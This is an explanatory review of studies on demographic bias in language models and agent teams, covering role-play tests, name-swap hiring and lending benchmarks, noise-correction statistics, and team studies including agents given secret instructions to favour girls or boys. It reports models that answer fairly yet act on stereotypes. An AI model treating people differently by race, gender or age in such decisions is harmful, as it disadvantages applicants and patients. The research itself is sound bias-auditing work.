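Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared models' answers with their behaviour in role play. They used four decisions, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood, and compared people by gender, race or political views, for 12 cases in all. In the question version, the model read that somebody had evacuated, then picked the person's most likely group, with "unknown" as an option. In the action version, it invented 100 characters from each group and then decided what each would do. The table shows how many of the 12 cases had a statistically significant gap between groups.

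| Model | When answering | When acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 11 |

The later models usually answered "unknown", but their characters behaved very differently depending on how they were described. With GPT-4o, 99 of 100 Asian characters stayed away from a protest after an official warning, while every Black and Native American character joined it. GPT-3 made most characters act alike whatever their description, so its low score for actions is not a sign of fairness.

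Much of the gap arose when the model invented the characters. The instructions for the flood case asked it to describe how likely each person was to evacuate. When the researchers removed that request, GPT-4o's gender and race gaps in this case disappeared. Guessing how members of a group behave is also different from deciding how to treat them, so these results don't show that the same models would reject job applicants because of race.

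The role-play results are more relevant to personal assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which act for a user and may have to guess what that user wants. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the role play with GPT-5.4 and found 506 everyday situations with a significant gap between groups of characters. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, less often than white, Black and Asian characters (40% compared with 57%). An assistant that made the same assumption about a real user might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving the user with fewer records for a later complaint.

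The researchers deliberately searched for such gaps, so the 506 they found don't measure how common the gaps are. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, and rewrote a situation up to three times if it produced no gap. But at a 5% significance threshold, four attempts per combination would produce only about 150 gaps by chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max also ranked the groups in the same order in 93% and 94% of the 306 cases the researchers retested. Most of the gaps therefore seem to be real patterns in how current models portray people.

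Human reviewers might not object to these patterns. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which cases most deserved a review for bias. Some participants dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed, and others objected to a gap because it contradicted a stereotype.

### Tests that change only a name

Karvonen and Marks ran a matched-profile test with CVs that differed only in the name. Such tests measure how a model treats other people, and economists have long used them to test human employers.

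*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the names on profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). Nothing else in the profiles indicated race or gender. Each profile had six versions, with names typical of white, Black and Hispanic men and women, such as Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez. The model gave each version a yes-or-no decision and a score, from 0 to 100 in hiring and from 1 to 5 in lending and triage. It received each version separately, so it could not compare them.

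Names convey more than race and gender. Ten volunteers rated the names without seeing any profile and identified the intended race every time. But they also judged Black names to suggest lower social status in 56% of ratings, compared with 0% for white names, and found them less familiar. They assumed that people with Hispanic names were foreign-born in 95% of ratings. They found white male names slightly harder to pronounce than most of the others. If a model scores Jose Rodriguez lower than Greg Walsh, the cause could be ethnicity, presumed immigration status or something else the name suggests. The applicant would lose out whatever the cause, but an employer couldn't tell from the test which association to correct.

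### Separating a group gap from noise

Language models often score the same application differently on a second run. Claude Haiku, the main model in AgentFairBench, did so about two-thirds of the time. Researchers therefore need to know how large a gap this noise alone would produce.

It is unfair to compare the spread across the six names (the highest score minus the lowest) with the difference between two runs of the same application, because six scores nearly always spread out more than two. If you roll two identical dice, the numbers differ by 1.9 on average, but if you roll six, the highest exceeds the lowest by 4.1 on average.

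When scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores averages 2.53 standard deviations, and the gap between two scores averages 1.13. The ratio of the first to the second is therefore about 2.25 even when names have no effect. This mistaken comparison accounts for nearly all of the ratio of about 2.4 that an earlier draft of AgentFairBench reported as evidence of substantial disparity.

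Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model approves a certain applicant 10% of the time, at random. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶), which is 2.6 times as often.

Morla and colleagues correct the error by comparing the spread of scores across six names with the spread that noise alone would produce among six scores. They estimate the noise separately for each profile, using repeated calls with the same name.

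Even the corrected ratio can miss a small but consistent bias. If scores vary by ten points at random and one group always gets two points less, the spread on any one application will hardly change, but that group's average over many applications will tend to be lower. To detect this, the researchers shuffle the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled group averages differ by as much as the real ones.

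### Small effects in hiring

The study collected 7,909 decisions between June and August 2026 from Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The only Haiku version in the records is 4.5, and there are no version numbers for Sonnet or Fable.

The results cover 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions. The corrected ratio was clearly above 1 in only two, both with Llama, and the same groups did not consistently do better in either. The shuffling test showed a consistent order in four combinations, all in hiring: two with Sonnet, one with Fable and one with Llama. White male names had the lowest average score in all four. The highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

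A difference that small can still matter near a cut-off. When Sonnet decided without reasoning first, it advanced 50% of the applications with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names. The first rate is 77% of the second, which fails the 80 percent rule. However, this was the only failure among the 34 combinations, and it is based on 24 invented applicants.

This is the opposite of the historical bias that researchers usually look for with name tests. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that models favoured Black candidates and women in realistic hiring prompts. The pattern is not universal, though. In one combination, Haiku gave Black male names the lowest scores, and the gap of 4.5 points was the largest in the study, although it narrowly missed significance. Morla and colleagues also cite research from 2024 in which models gave the least favourable advice about people with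 Black women's names.

The pattern may come from particular names rather than from race or gender. Each group had only five names, so one or two unusual ones could have a large influence, and the white male names included the hardest to pronounce, Geoffrey Schroeder. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, white male names still scored lowest in three of the four combinations. The pattern also appeared in 12 hiring profiles added later, which makes it less likely to be an accident of the original 12.

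The lack of an effect in lending and triage is weaker evidence. Each had only 12 profiles, and Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. A clinician who reviewed the triage cases objected that triage sets the order in which patients get care and does not reject anyone.

### Does deliberation make the bias worse?

Morla and colleagues' Bias Conduction Framework predicts that disparities can grow as a system adds steps before acting. To test this theory, they instructed the model to decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between a supporter and a sceptic, or choose whether to request one more piece of information before deciding. Another version of the instructions was as long as the reasoning version but contained no request for reasoning, to check whether length alone made a difference.

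Disparities did not grow steadily with more deliberation. Of the four consistent hiring effects, two appeared when the model decided directly and two when it simulated a debate. When Llama could ask for information in lending decisions, the corrected ratio rose sharply, but the shuffling test showed no consistent order among the groups.

This is a weak test of the theory because every version used a single call to the model. The debate took place inside one response, and requests for more information went unanswered. The results show the effect of different instructions, but an agent that searches for records, reads them and acts on them over many steps could behave differently. With only 24 hiring profiles, the study also had about a one-in-three chance of missing a moderate bias (half the size of the typical noise).

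It also cannot show whether models discriminate more when they make decisions than when they answer questions, because every version required a decision. Li, Shirado and Das made that comparison, but only for role play.

An agent that requests more information from some groups than from others puts an extra burden on them. Haiku asked for more information in 17% of hiring cases with Black female names and 8% of those with white female names, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

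### Teams that discuss a case

Combining several models can create a disparity even if the models don't communicate. Suppose three models each judge 100 men and 100 women and make 20 mistakes in each group. If they make different mistakes about the men but the same mistakes about the women, a majority vote will be right about every man and wrong about 20 women. The team is then 20 percentage points less accurate for women, although each model is equally accurate for both groups. With a different pattern of overlapping mistakes, voting could instead remove a gap that every model had.

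Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, studied teams of three different models that discussed each case for up to five rounds, stopping once they agreed. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk. Each record stated the person's sex. The study used two forms of discussion, one in which the models saw each other's answers from the start and one in which each wrote a draft before seeing the others' answers.

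The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the income teams.

| Team | Gap for each member alone | Gap for the team (shared from the start, drafts first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

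The first team had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. For every team, the researchers calculated the percentage change from each member's gap to the team's. The 95th percentile below is the change that only one comparison in 20 exceeded.

| Gap between men and women in | Income: median | Income: 95th percentile | Credit: median | Credit: 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
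| Accuracy | −3% | +38% | −8% | +45% |
| True positive rate | −80% | +63% | −80% | +69% |
| False positive rate | −12% | +221% | −16% | +238% |
| Positive predictive value | +6% | +418% | +10% | +170% |

Discussion usually reduced the gaps, except those in positive predictive value, but it sometimes made them much larger. Madigan and colleagues conclude that testing a team's members is not enough to determine how fair the team is.

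That advice is sound, but the largest percentages exaggerate the danger. A 3-point increase is a 300% rise if the gap starts at 1 point, but only a 30% rise if it starts at 10. Because each team is compared with each of its members, the same team can also count as both better and worse. With drafts first, the third team's gap was 24% larger than Claude Sonnet 4's but 37% smaller than Grok 4's. With 488 people, a change of two or three points can come from a few different answers.

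The study also did not compare discussion with a simple vote, so some of the changes may come from overlap in the models' mistakes rather than from their discussion. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025.

### Confidence in one option is not the same as group bias

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, conclude more pessimistically that teams consistently amplify bias. They wrote 70 scenarios, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race, such as three patients who need the same kidney. An agent gave each candidate a probability and explained its choice. The next agent read that explanation before giving its own probabilities, and so on down a chain of four agents.

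The study measures bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally an agent divides 100% among the candidates. If p₁ is the smallest of k probabilities and pₖ the largest, then:

G = [sum of (2i − k − 1) × pᵢ] / (k − 1)

With three candidates, this is the highest probability minus the lowest. An even split scores 0, and complete certainty scores 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.4, and a later answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.6, a 50% increase. Scores in the paper's worked examples are a third smaller, but the percentage increase is the same.

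The score generally rose along the chain in all eight models tested. Giving the agents different professions or roles did not prevent the rise, although an agent told to criticise the others sometimes lowered the score temporarily. In a more densely connected design, the score reached 2.0 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini, 1.2 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.4 times with a mixture of the two.

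These numbers show that agents become more confident after reading each other's reasons, but not which groups benefit. Suppose the first agent gives a woman 50% in one scenario and a man 50% in the next, with 25% for each of the other two candidates. If the last agent raises both figures to 80% and gives the others 10% each, the average score rises from 0.25 to 0.7, but the team still favours one woman and one man. Conversely, a team that always gave a woman 40% and two men 30% each would score only 0.1, even though its first choice was always a woman.

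The agents' confidence can also be justified. In the kidney example, the candidates were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents gave the youngest 80% to 90% because a younger patient would probably benefit for longer. People disagree about whether that is unfair, but the preference didn't arise arbitrarily from conversation. The agents were also instructed to consider age, race and gender.

Li, Gao and Wang did examine which groups the agents favoured. The last agent in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 models tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. This is better evidence of group bias, but it covers only the last agent, so it doesn't show that the preference grew along the chain. It is also unclear what being chosen means in some scenarios. In one, the agents considered whether to suspend a user's account for borderline hate speech, and they "prioritised" a 100-year-old Hispanic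 woman because her case was the most ethically complex. That could mean protecting her account or suspending it.

Most of the models were old by 2026, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a separate example using the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents divided their probabilities evenly among visa applicants until the researchers added a sentence saying young people often produce innovative achievements. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and the others did so with even more confidence. The researchers call the sentence neutral, but it is a generalisation about age, so its effect is not surprising. Still, the example shows how one biased document could influence a whole chain of agents.

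### Teams told to favour a group

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which secondary school students would fail a course. Some agents had secret instructions to favour girls, or boys, in borderline cases. The researchers measured the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's, so a positive total means the gap between the groups moved in the instructed direction. For example, if an instruction to favour girls lowers their rate from 40% to 30% and raises the rate for boys from 40% to 45%, the effect is 15 percentage points.

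In the simpler team, one agent summarised patterns in the data and another made the predictions. The full team added an ordinary predictive model, trained on the same student records, and a third agent as judge. If the predictive model and the prediction agent agreed on pass or fail, the system used the model's estimate; otherwise, the judge decided.

The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of instructions to favour girls in maths. In the first two columns, only the prediction agent had the instruction. The last two columns are for the full team. One gives the sum of the effects when each agent had the instruction separately, and the other gives the effect when all three had it together.

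| Model | Simpler team | Full team | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 47.6 | 7.7 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.3 | 4.4 | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Adding the predictive model and the judge cut the average effect of one biased agent from 20.5 points to 5.4, a 74% reduction. The reduction ranged from 30% for Claude to 84% for Gemini.

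The protection was weaker when the judge was biased too. With Gemini, instructing all three agents brought the effect back to 36.6 points, almost double the sum of the separate effects. Wu and colleagues conclude that teams amplify bias beyond the sum of their members' biases. Their figures support this for only two of the five models, and GPT-5.4's excess of 3 points is within the margin of error. Gemini's excess fell to under 3 points when the researchers repeated the test with grades in Portuguese. The maths test set had only about 79 students.

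Shared biases are a realistic concern, because a company may build a whole team of agents from one model. But a secret instruction is much simpler than historical bias. The predictive model helped here because it had no such instruction. If it had learned from unfair grades, its agreement with the agents would have made the result look more reliable than it was.

### Current models and real decisions

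Wu and colleagues' study and Alexander and colleagues' role-play tests used much newer models than the other two studies of teams. Neither measures how often current agents discriminate against real applicants, since one planted bias and the other searched for it.

Developers publish some bias results in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. The bias section of one Claude system card from Anthropic covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a question-answering test. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 generally did as well as or better than Opus 4.7 on a group of safety tests that includes bias. A model that does well on such tests could still make unfair decisions about loans or jobs, just as GPT-4o gave fair answers but produced stereotyped characters.

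None of the experiments on agents and teams followed a system making decisions about real people. Alexander and colleagues recommend studying deployed agents, which may infer a user's background from past conversations and act on it over many steps. A small mistaken assumption could then affect several decisions.

Employers can test their own agents before that research is done. A full AgentFairBench run of 1,080 decisions cost about $2.20 with Claude Haiku. An employer could replace the invented profiles with its own job descriptions and let the agent use its real tools. New York City already requires yearly audits of certain hiring software. The audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but Morla and colleagues point out that they don't check whether an agent asks some groups for more evidence than others.
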